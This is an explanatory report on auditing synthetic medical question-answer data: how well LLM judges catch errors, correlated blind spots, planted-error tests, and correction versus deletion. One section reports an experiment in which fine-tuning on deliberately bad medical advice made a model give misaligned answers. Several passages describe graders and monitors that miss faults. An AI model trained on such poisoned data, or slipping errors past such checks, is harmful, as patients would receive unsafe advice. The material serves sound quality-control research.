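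The measure was AUC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Clinicians using these judges would have to read at least 90% of all the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones, so the judges would save them almost no work.

When a judge and a clinician both labelled an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases and identified entirely different omissions in 30.2%. In one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. A program that revised the answer using the judge's comments would not add the clinician's warning.

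When a judge flagged an answer that the clinician considered complete, the details it found missing were usually not essential. The judges' explanations for passing answers that the clinician considered incomplete usually didn't mention the clinician's concern.

These results call for some caution because GPT-5 Mini was one of the judges and also compared the reasons. In the larger of the two datasets, another model had also applied the clinicians' criteria. The judges did worse on the other dataset, where clinicians had identified the omissions in 540 answers themselves, and their AUC was at most 0.56. But Cahoon and colleagues found that clinicians also disagree with one another about completeness, so a second clinician wouldn't have matched the first perfectly either.

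### Shared blind spots

Adding a second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of faulty pairs, and the developer rejects any pair that either one flags. Together they miss 4% of faulty pairs (0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they miss exactly the same pairs.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. If each judge misses a share m of the faulty pairs and the correlation between their misses is φ, then

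share missed by both = m² + φ × m(1 − m)

| Correlation φ | Faulty pairs missed by both judges, if m = 20% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.24 | 8% |
| 0.39 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |

The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a study of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' main task was to judge whether one text entails another, as a verifier does when it checks a claim against a source. None of the material was specifically medical.

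If k judges have an average error correlation φ, they provide as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, barely above the best single model's 71.8%.

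Many of these items were ambiguous, and the "correct" answer was the most common choice among 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. A wrong dose is less open to interpretation, so the correlation for medical errors could be quite different.

Choosing judges from different model families probably helps a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average error correlation was 0.24 between different models and 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges trained the same way from different random starting points. But ten judges were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family did not eliminate shared errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can all learn the same outdated blood pressure threshold.

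The evidence from medical training data is mixed. In the image-question study, Huang and colleagues compared GLM and Qwen as judges of questions that GLM had written. Using Qwen instead of GLM raised the smaller trained model's average score from 54.59% to 55.85%, but lowered the larger one's from 58.08% to 57.56%.

Low agreement between judges can also be a bad sign. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models classify answers to simulated mental-health patients. The average kappa across all categories was only 0.118. Two of the judges agreed just 16% of the time on whether an answer advised the patient to seek medical care, so at least one of them must often have been wrong. The team recommends using several judges and publishing how well they agree, which would at least reveal this kind of problem.

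Rejecting a question-answer pair whenever any judge objects catches more faulty pairs but also rejects more sound ones. If two judges each wrongly flag 10% of sound pairs and miss 20% of faulty ones, and their errors are independent, this rule rejects 19% of sound pairs and misses 4% of faulty ones. Requiring both judges to object lowers the first figure to 1% but raises the second to 36%.

### The case for model judges

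The main advantage of model judges is scale. Liu and colleagues' experiment produced 684,000 evaluations. People would have taken about 22,800 hours at the two minutes per judgement that the ClinIQLink reviewers needed. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give cost as one reason for using models to grade open-ended medical answers, and they use two judges from different companies for most tasks. They also found that some newer models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, so a judge can sometimes improve on the references it receives.

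On some tasks, model judges agree well with people. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of errors in chest X-ray interpretation, reports that a model's severity ratings were within one point of human ratings for 97.1% of samples. This test is lenient because the most severe rating was 3. The evidence from MedVAL is stronger because its trained verifier was not much worse than a physician at grading risk.

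High agreement can mislead when faults are rare. DeLucia and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenBioLLM-70B agreed with human annotators on missing content 89% of the time. In their own tests, the same model performed close to chance.

For training data, though, a judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, because discarded pairs are easy to replace. Suppose 600 of 10,000 pairs are faulty, and a judge catches 80% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of the sound ones. The developer loses 940 sound pairs, but the share of faulty pairs falls from 6% to 1.4%. If the judge catches only 30% of the faulty pairs, their share falls only to 4.7%. A developer can estimate the judge's catch rate by planting known errors in the pairs and counting how many it flags.

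## Measuring how many errors an audit misses

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 generated question-answer pairs and flags 1,420. Clinicians read every flagged pair and find that 480 are faulty, so about a third of the flags were right. They still don't know how many of the 8,580 pairs the verifier accepted are faulty, because nobody has read those.

Two very different situations fit these numbers:

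| | Faulty pairs in the dataset | Flagged | Missed | Faulty share of accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good verifier | 600 | 480 | 120 | 1.4% |
| Poor verifier, worse data | 1,200 | 480 | 720 | 8.4% |

The flagged pairs could look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, clinicians can review a sample of the accepted pairs, or the developer can plant known errors and count how many the verifier flags.

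In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch from a food-ordering chatbot, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch. Much of the problem was in the code around the model judge. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check did not use these notes and failed a conversation only if the chatbot stopped working or broke a fixed rule. A test of a verifier should therefore include the code that acts on its verdicts.

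### The residual error rate

The residual error rate is the share of faulty pairs among those the developer keeps. It depends on the initial error rate e, the verifier's detection rate d and its false alarm rate f.

A share e of all pairs is faulty, and the verifier misses 1 − d of these, so e(1 − d) of all pairs are faulty and stay in the data. The other 1 − e are sound, and the verifier accepts 1 − f of them, so (1 − e)(1 − f) of all pairs are sound and stay. Therefore

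residual error rate = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

With e = 6%, d = 80% and f = 10%, the figures from the earlier example of a model judge, this is

0.06 × 0.20 / (0.06 × 0.20 + 0.94 × 0.90) = 0.012 / 0.858 = 1.4%

The share of flagged pairs that are truly faulty is

ed / [ed + (1 − e)f] = 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.094) = 34%

If the developer generates a million pairs, the verifier flags 142,000 and accepts 858,000, and 12,000 of the accepted pairs are faulty.

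The share of flags that are correct is a poor measure of the residual error rate. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, 84% of flags would be correct instead of 34%, but the residual error rate would fall only from 1.4% to 1.3%. Lowering it much further requires a verifier that catches more of the faulty pairs.

A developer who knows d and f can also estimate the initial error rate from p, the share of pairs that the verifier flags:

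e = (p − f) / (d − f)

In the example, (0.142 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) recovers the 6%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because d − f is then small. If the developer believes the false alarm rate is 8% when it is really 10%, the estimate of e with the verifier above rises from 6% to 8.6%. With a judge that catches only 30% of faulty pairs, the same mistake raises it to 14.5%.

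### Blind review of accepted pairs

The most direct way to estimate how many errors an audit misses is to have clinicians judge a random sample of accepted pairs without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The share of accepted pairs they find faulty estimates the residual error rate. Mixing in some flagged pairs helps keep the clinicians from assuming that every pair has already passed a check.

Reviewing the flagged pairs as well gives the detection rate. If 1.4% of the 8,580 accepted pairs are faulty, the verifier missed about 120. It caught 480, so it detected 480 of about 600 faulty pairs, or 80%.

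The November 2026 cardiology audit, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, includes both kinds of review. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from four European heart guidelines. The researchers did this three times with each of four ways of searching the guidelines.

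The researchers sorted the 606 refuted claims, counting repeats, into the four groups described earlier, and an internist checked every claim they had labeled a true hallucination. GPT-5.4 then served as a second judge, using the same passages and instructions as the verifier.

| Result of the audit | Claims | Second judge: refuted | Second judge: supported | Second judge: unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
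| True hallucination | 284 | 234 | 13 | 37 |
| Verifier's mistake | 235 | 113 | 72 | 50 |
| Correct by another source | 50 | 21 | 2 | 27 |
| Follows another guideline version | 37 | 15 | 8 | 14 |

Only 47% of the claims the verifier refuted were true hallucinations, so counting all of them as hallucinations would give about twice the true number. Some of the 37 claims that follow another guideline version may still be factual errors if that version is outdated.

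The second judge confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations, but it also refuted 48% of the claims that the verifier had refuted by mistake. If a developer acted only on the 383 claims that both models refuted, 61% of them would be true hallucinations, but the developer would miss 50 of the 284 true hallucinations. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have had some of the blind spots that caused the errors.

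The researchers also gave the second judge 300 claims that the verifier had marked as supported, and it disputed 11 of them. Over all 906 claims, the two models agreed 74.2% of the time on whether to refute a claim (kappa = 0.505).

The internist then reviewed 100 of the 300 supported claims without seeing either model's verdict. These were all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the others. Three of the 11 and two of the 89 were wrong. The raw figure of 5% is too high, because the review included every disputed claim. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

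(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so about 452 of them were probably wrong, though the number could be anywhere from 95 to 963.

The 3.2% that the researchers call a miss rate is the residual error rate, the share of accepted claims that are wrong. The share of wrong claims that the verifier accepted is much higher. If it caught 284 hallucinations and missed 452, its detection rate was only 39%. The rate would be 75% if it missed 95 and 23% if it missed 963. By the same arithmetic, the false alarm rate was only about 2%, but more than half of the flags were wrong because sound claims far outnumbered hallucinations.

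All five errors the internist found were small changes to real details rather than invented ones. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another presented a moderate recommendation as strong. The second judge had refuted three of the five and marked a fourth as unverifiable. Disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as the others, so a clinician with little time should read the disputed ones first.

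One internist did all the clinical review, and 100 claims is a small sample. The sample also left out claims that the verifier had marked as unverifiable, although the system let those through too.

The audit's combined detection rate of 100% means very little, because its list of true hallucinations included only those that at least one of the four search methods had caught. The list had 284 entries, or 59 distinct hallucinations after repeats were grouped. A single run with one search method caught 36% to 41% of the 59, and three runs caught 71% to 80%. The true rates are probably lower, since the list leaves out any hallucination that every run missed. However, each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some runs may have missed hallucinations only because their answers didn't contain them.

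### Planting known errors

Blind review takes a long time when faults are rare. At an error rate of 6%, a clinician has to read about 3,300 pairs to find 200 faulty ones. A developer can instead take 200 pairs that clinicians have approved, put one error in each, and mix them with the rest before the verifier runs. If the verifier flags 160 of the 200 altered pairs, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 85%. The developer then has to remove the planted errors before training.

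The developer could plant the errors from the leaflet example, such as the swapped weight or the missing four-dose limit. The developer needs to measure the detection rate for each type separately, because a high average can hide a type that the audit always misses. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test of AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. The benchmark's grader caught 91% of the planted faults, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check.

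The same fault also occurred in ordinary runs, where it had not been planted. A rule-based checker flagged nine of the 587 ordinary runs that the grader had accepted. In each, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. Of the planted faults, the rule-based checker caught 71%, a majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and the two methods together caught 97%.

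A verifier that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the developer should also run it on the unaltered versions of the same pairs. A strict score credits the verifier only if it flags the altered version and passes the original. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) applies pairwise scoring to 15 models on clinical notes with and without a planted error, and calls the standard scores for such notes misleading.

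### Dosage errors and rubric graders

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used planted errors to test graders that follow a rubric. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 answered 500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then inserted a single error into a copy of each answer, with a separate copy for each of 13 error types that suited the answer.

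A program confirmed that the rest of the answer had hardly changed. A dosage error, for example, could add or remove at most six tokens. Another model confirmed that the intended error was present and could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. GPT-4.1 then graded the original and altered answers separately, one criterion at a time. The team repeated the experiment on two other medical test sets, with GPT-5.4 as the grader for HealthBench Professional.

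| Test set and type of error | Altered answer scored lower (%) | Same score (%) | Altered answer scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all types | 31.1 | 57.7 | 11.2 |
| HealthBench, urgent problem treated as minor | 72.8 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| HealthBench, dosage | 19.9 | 68.5 | 11.6 |
| LiveMedBench, dosage | 8.9 | 84.6 | 6.5 |
| HealthBench Professional, dosage | 3.6 | 92.7 | 3.6 |

Even the 19.9% probably overstates how often the HealthBench grader detected a wrong dose. A wrong dose shouldn't improve an answer, so noise probably explains most of the 11.6% that scored higher, and it will have lowered some scores too. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same answers again, the outcome changed for 13% of the pairs. On HealthBench Professional, the grader did no better than chance with dosage errors.

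The rubrics fail because a criterion catches a wrong dose only if it states the correct one. If a criterion requires a dose based on the child's weight, an answer with 315 mg for the 12 kg toddler can still earn full marks. Adding criteria produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria often favored the altered answer. A stronger grader helped somewhat. On a similar set of altered HealthBench answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the altered version lower in 39.8% of cases, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4.1.

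Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against evidence from the web, using 380 pairs in which the original and altered answers had received the same rubric score. The checker flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct. A checker like this will often flag an altered answer for an unrelated reason, so a developer should count a detection only if the flag concerns the planted error.

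### Checking that the planted error is there

Language models sometimes make mistakes when planting errors, as the earlier examples from X-ray reports showed. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. A version of GPT-4 from early 2024 wrote chest X-ray reports and inserted errors into copies of them. A radiologist and a radiology resident then reviewed 198 of the altered reports, each meant to contain one specific error.

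| Intended error | Reports | Correctly inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped | 66 | 63 (95%) |
| Misheard or misspelled word | 70 | 58 (83%) |
| Negation | 48 | 30 (63%) |
| One subtype of interval change, an error that alters a key detail | 14 | 8 (57%) |

The last figure comes from only 14 reports, so its 95% interval runs from 33% to 79%. In most of the failed negation errors, the model had left the finding out of the report's conclusion instead of contradicting it.

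Failed insertions make a verifier look worse than it is. If a share v of the planted errors are really there, the verifier will flag

vd + (1 − v)f

of the altered texts. With v = 63%, d = 80% and f = 10%, that is 54%. A developer who didn't check the insertions would conclude that the verifier misses almost half of all negation errors, when it misses a fifth.

A planted error can also be harmless. Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, assess 117 altered answers, with two reviewers for each answer. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Every reviewer thought so for dosage errors, but only half did for invented evidence, such as a fictional study cited to support a correct figure.

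### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A verifier that does well on planted errors may do much worse on real ones. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a test on image captions, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.64 for locating planted errors and 0.10 for locating real ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. A planted error is a local change to otherwise correct text, whereas a real one may fit everything the model wrote around it. The study still suggests that planted errors are useful for ranking models.

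There is also evidence that detection can carry over from planted errors to genuine ones. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on planted errors in scientific peer reviews found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 reviews. But its false alarm rate was 22.1%, and with only 20 errors, its true detection rate could be as low as 84%. Neither study involved medical answers.

The way people choose the errors can make them easier to find. For *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025), medical students planted errors by hand in 244 hospital notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. Even so, two doctors who read notes from the full test set, which also included texts based on exam questions, correctly judged whether a text contained an error only 80% and 72% of the time. A wrong dose in a two-sentence answer about a fever medicine may contradict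 nothing else in the text, which could make it harder to find.

Sun and colleagues also ran two models on 55,339 real reports, and both models found the same type of error in 606. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these and both confirmed the error in 99. For negation errors, both confirmed only 12 of 50, although at least 73% of each model's negation flags had been correct in the test with planted errors. Much of the drop probably occurred because half of the test reports contained errors, while the share in the hospital was surely far lower. The radiologists did not review any reports that the models had not flagged, so the detection rate on real errors is unknown.

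If a verifier catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, the residual error rate in the earlier example is 4.1% rather than 1.4%. A small blind review of accepted pairs can reveal a difference that large.

A developer can also make the generator produce more mistakes of its own. *Mycelium* (2026) calls these errors semi-natural and gives the example of withholding the text that a model needs to answer a question. For the fever medicine, the generator could write answers without the leaflet, and clinicians could label the mistakes. This takes more of the clinicians' time than swapping digits, but the errors should be closer to those in the real data.

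### Records to keep

Planted errors are useful only if the developer can later tell which findings came from the verifier. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (Chang and Zhu, September 2026) describes a project where this went wrong. The project's software had planted 69 errors in 47 artificial Japanese care notes. Human reviewers finished 22 of the notes, where they confirmed 22 of the planted errors, rejected 9, and added 79 errors of their own.

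The software stored the planted errors under the name "judgeCards", as though a model judge had found them. Its scoring code would then give a precision of 22 / (22 + 9) = 0.710 and a recall of 22 / (22 + 79) = 0.218. But the project had no saved output from an independent judge for these notes, so the scores would be the same however accurate a judge was. The 0.710 is the share of the reviewed planted errors that people accepted as errors, and the 0.218 is the planted share of all the errors on the final list.

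Chang and Zhu recommend keeping four separate records:

- every planted error, with the text before and after the change and the intended type of error;
- everything the verifier reported, with the exact model, prompt and settings, including cases where it found nothing;
- the reviewers' decision on each of the verifier's reports;
- any other errors the reviewers found themselves.

The verifier must not see the list of planted errors. Reviewers have to judge every report that counts toward the score, and they need a written procedure for finding what the verifier missed. The test items have to stay fixed and separate from those used to adjust the prompt, and the developer needs a fixed rule for deciding when a report matches a planted error. If any of these is missing, Chang and Zhu would list the rate as unknown. The project's software, however, returned a perfect score of 1.0 when it had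 nothing to count. Similar code could show a developer a 100% detection rate for dosage errors when none were planted.

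## Removing, correcting or regenerating faulty pairs

A developer can delete a flagged question-answer pair, correct it, or have a model write a new one. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, deleting all 1,420 pairs the verifier flagged takes no clinician time but loses 940 sound ones. Clinicians would need about 47 hours to review the flagged pairs at two minutes each.

### What deletion removes

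Deleting faulty pairs will probably remove a larger share of the pairs on rare diseases, because generators are least reliable on those diseases. A common disease with 1,000 pairs can lose 100 and still be well covered, but a rare one with four pairs may disappear from the dataset.

Deletion can also remove a whole type of question. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) describes a test set of 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. Software that included a language model wrote the reference answers, which a grader treats as correct. Stinard, an emergency physician, then reviewed 120 of the questions, along with two answers to each from Claude Opus 4.6. The safety ratings in the table are for Claude's answers, not the reference answers.

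| Question type | Faulty reference answers (%) | Claude's answers: minor safety concern (%) | Claude's answers: potentially harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between hospital stays | 100 | 74.2 | 9.7 |
| Past conditions | 63.3 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Uncertainty | 60.0 | 35.0 | 7.5 |
| Current state | 56.7 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| Negation | 50.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Order of events | 50.0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Conditional statements | 45.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
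| Duration | 35.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Family history | 30.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Each question type has only 10 to 40 ratings, so the 10% for negation is a single answer. Even so, all the reviewed reference answers to "change" questions were faulty, mostly because the software mixed up drugs given in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. Deleting the faulty items would remove every reviewed "change" question, the type on which Claude's answers raised the most safety concerns.

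### The versions of ClinicalBench

Stinard corrected the reference answers instead, and published both the original and the corrected version. No physician had reviewed version 1. Version 2 has 54 corrections from a small pilot review, which raised the tested models' scores by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The review of 120 questions used version 2 and still found 56% of the reference answers faulty. Two outside physicians reviewed a smaller set and found 61% to 64% faulty.

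For version 3, which was still a plan in May 2026, Stinard sorted the 120 questions into 45 to keep, 55 that need a new answer and 20 that need a new question.

Correcting faulty answers one at a time did not fix their causes. The software often treated "history of heart failure" as a condition that had resolved, though doctors usually mean a chronic one. Misreadings of clinical language like this accounted for 28 of the 78 problem questions. Fixing the rule and regenerating every answer that depends on it would probably correct more errors than further editing by hand.

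### How regeneration can repeat an error

Regenerating a pair without changing the input can repeat the same error. Suppose the guideline dose of a fever medicine has fallen from 15 to 10 mg/kg, but the generator still gives the old dose in 80% of its answers. Suppose also that the verifier catches 80% of faulty answers and rejects 10% of correct ones.

For 100 questions about this medicine, the generator writes 80 faulty answers and 20 sound ones. The verifier accepts 16 of the faulty answers and 18 of the sound ones. If the developer deletes the rejected pairs, 34 pairs remain, of which 16 (47%) are faulty. If the developer instead regenerates each rejected answer until the verifier accepts one, and the attempts are independent, the faulty share is still 47%, but the dataset keeps all 100 questions. It then has about 47 faulty pairs, nearly three times as many as after deletion.

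The developer should change something before regenerating a faulty pair, for example by adding the current guideline to the prompt or having code insert the dose. Limiting the number of attempts also makes sense, because a question that keeps failing probably needs a clinician.

### Deleting or correcting bad medical advice

Epifano compared deleting faulty examples with correcting them. The training set contained 6,849 examples of deliberately bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat examples. Epifano took a random selection of the bad examples and either deleted them or had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite correct their answers, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version of the training set. The fine-tuning trained only a small set of weights added to one layer of the model.

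Each model answered each of 56 questions 20 times, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the answers were misaligned. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

| Bad examples changed | Misaligned after deletion (%) | Misaligned after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 10% | 28.4 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.8 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 26.3 | 14.1 |

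When 10% of the bad examples are corrected, the advantage over deletion could be due to chance. The advantage is 7.3 points at 25% (95% interval 1.5 to 13.2) and 12.3 points at 50% (10.0 to 14.5). Correcting a quarter of the bad examples also beat deletion by 5.1 points on Gemma 4 12B and by 14.9 points on a set of bad financial advice.

The share of bad examples doesn't fully explain these results. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples led to fewer misaligned answers than deleting half of them, even though it left a larger share of the training set bad (37.5% versus 33%). One likely reason is that after deletion, every remaining example from the medical set was bad.

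The design also made deletion look somewhat weaker than it is. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with fewer examples trained on each one more often. Deleting half of the bad examples therefore reduced total exposure to bad advice by only about a third.

Correction also improved medical answers. On 200 held-out medical questions, correcting a quarter of the bad examples raised the average quality score by 17.3 points out of 100, while deleting them raised it by 4.5. Neither the bad examples nor their repair had much effect on MedQA exam scores, where none of the 17 fine-tuned models that Epifano tested differed from the original Qwen by more than 0.31 points.

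To test whether rewording alone would help, Epifano had the rewriter paraphrase 10% of the bad answers but keep their bad advice. The misalignment rate was 29.6%, compared with 28.5% for the unchanged data and 24.8% after real corrections. Correct content therefore seems to matter, although with only three runs, the paraphrases could still have had a small effect.

Adding correct answers to other questions can also help. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and correction.

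Correcting the quarter of examples that a model judge rated most harmful lowered misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter. The judge's ratings cost a few dollars, while influence functions and similar methods took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The method Epifano selected failed to predict the effect of deleting new groups of examples.

### Repairing a model after training

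The models trained on the unchanged data gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Epifano also trained these models on 1,712 more examples.

| Further training data | Misaligned answers afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Corrected answers to questions that had bad ones | 2.4 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9 |

A developer who discovers bad advice in the data after training may be able to undo much of the misalignment without finding every bad pair. But after the repair, medical answer quality was still 10.5 to 12.8 points below the original model's 85.5, and Epifano did not test whether the repair survives further training.

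### How far this applies to accidental errors

The misalignment results are probably weak evidence about accidental errors. Half of Epifano's training set was deliberately harmful, while most of the medical answers in an ordinary set of generated pairs are sound. Deleting the faulty 6% would still leave thousands of correct medical examples.

If most pairs about a medicine give the right dose, deleting a wrong one is enough. If the wrong pair is the only one about that medicine, deleting it leaves the model dependent on its earlier training, while correcting it adds the right dose to the training data. Correction is therefore most worthwhile for rare diseases and drugs that few pairs cover. Retraining on corrected MedCalc-Bench labels showed a benefit, but the experiment did not compare correction with deletion.

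Accidental errors are harder to correct, however. A rewriter can spot what is wrong with advice never to visit a doctor, but it may miss that 315 mg should be 180 mg. Even for obviously bad advice, 7.9% of the 1,712 rewritten answers failed a strict quality threshold in GPT-5.6 Luna's grading.

### Corrections that introduce new errors

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of having a model revise its own text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turned summaries of hospital stays into discharge instructions for patients, and clinicians counted the hallucinations.

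| Method | Total | Unsupported medications | Unsupported numbers | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 29 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Revision guided by a prompted detector | 22 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Revision guided by MedCAT, a medical concept matcher | 25 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Preference training | 15 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Without a detector, Llama fixed most of the contradictions but added medications and numbers that weren't in the source. An instruction to "check and improve this answer" could therefore make a dataset worse. It is safer to give the model the flagged claim and the source passage, and to ask it to change only that claim.

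### Training on the faulty version as well

The method in the last row of the table uses errors as training material. The researchers paired each original text with its revision, which had fewer detected hallucinations, and trained Llama to prefer the revision. In the fever medicine example, the question would be about a 12 kg toddler, with 180 mg as the preferred answer and 315 mg as the rejected one.

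They used direct preference optimization. For a question q, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it lowers

L = −log σ(β[log(p(w | q) / p₀(w | q)) − log(p(l | q) / p₀(l | q))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the model before this training, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant that controls how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the right answer more likely. This method increases the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one.

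Hallucinations fell from 29 to 15, and the model no longer needed a detector or revisions when writing. For Llama-3.2-3B they fell from 26 to 13, but for Gemma-3-4B only from 15 to 13. These counts are small and come from the best-performing version of the method. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on instructions written by clinicians raised the count to 57, perhaps because clinicians include facts from elsewhere in the record.

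Llama-3.1-8B improved only in unsupported claims, which fell from 21 to 7. Contradicted facts stayed at 8, so the study offers little evidence that the method would fix wrong doses. Training also reinforces the detector's mistakes. For example, a checker that relies on an outdated leaflet would label the old dose as preferred and the current one as rejected.

### From cheap checks to costly ones

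Running the cheapest checks first leaves fewer pairs for the expensive ones. A sensible order is:

1. Ordinary code checks the format, compares stored parameters with the text and recomputes doses. Before deleting duplicates, it flags identical questions with different doses, because at least one answer must be wrong.
2. A language model compares each claim with the source passage.
3. For claims without a source, a judge model searches current guidelines.
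4. Clinicians read the flagged pairs that the developer wants to keep, starting with doses and urgent symptoms, along with a blind sample of accepted pairs.

If the developer plans to delete any pair that fails a check, checking can stop at the first failure. If the developer plans to correct faulty pairs, each pair should go through every automatic check, so that whoever corrects it sees all the faults at once.

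A corrected pair has to go back to the first step, because changing one number can make the answer contradict itself. For example, if an answer gives 315 mg per dose and a daily maximum of 1,260 mg, an editor might change the dose to 180 mg but overlook the maximum, which should be 720 mg.

### What to record for each pair

This invented record is for the toddler's fever medicine.

| Field | Example |
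|---|---|
| Source and version | Manufacturer's leaflet, third edition, dosing section |
| Generator | Exact model version, prompt, settings and date |
| Parameters | 12 kg; 15 mg/kg; 180 mg per dose; at most four doses in 24 hours |
| Checks passed | Dose recomputation and source check, with the version and date of each |
| Edits | Dose changed from 315 to 180 mg; original answer kept |
| Reviewer | Pharmacist's identifier, decision and date |

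Recording the leaflet edition and the version of each check with every pair shows which pairs to recheck when the leaflet changes or a bug turns up in the dose calculator. Keeping the original answer alongside the corrected one allows preference training and lets a reviewer undo a bad correction. Edits can be numerous; in SafeMed-R1, physicians revised 16% of the items.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

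The European Union's AI Act will also make data quality a legal requirement for some medical AI. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It sets no maximum error rate. Developers must also manage where the data comes from and how they label and clean it, and a record for each pair would help them document this.

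Article 10 does not apply to these systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it:

- from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage;
- from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

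A chatbot that offers only general health information may fall into neither group. A system on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly.

The amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the data quality requirements but allows the European Commission to limit them where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. A separate European Commission proposal on medical devices (2025) would change the list in Annex I. If it moved medical devices to Section B, Article 10 would no longer apply to them directly.

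Developers also have no official method for showing that their data is sufficiently free of errors. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.
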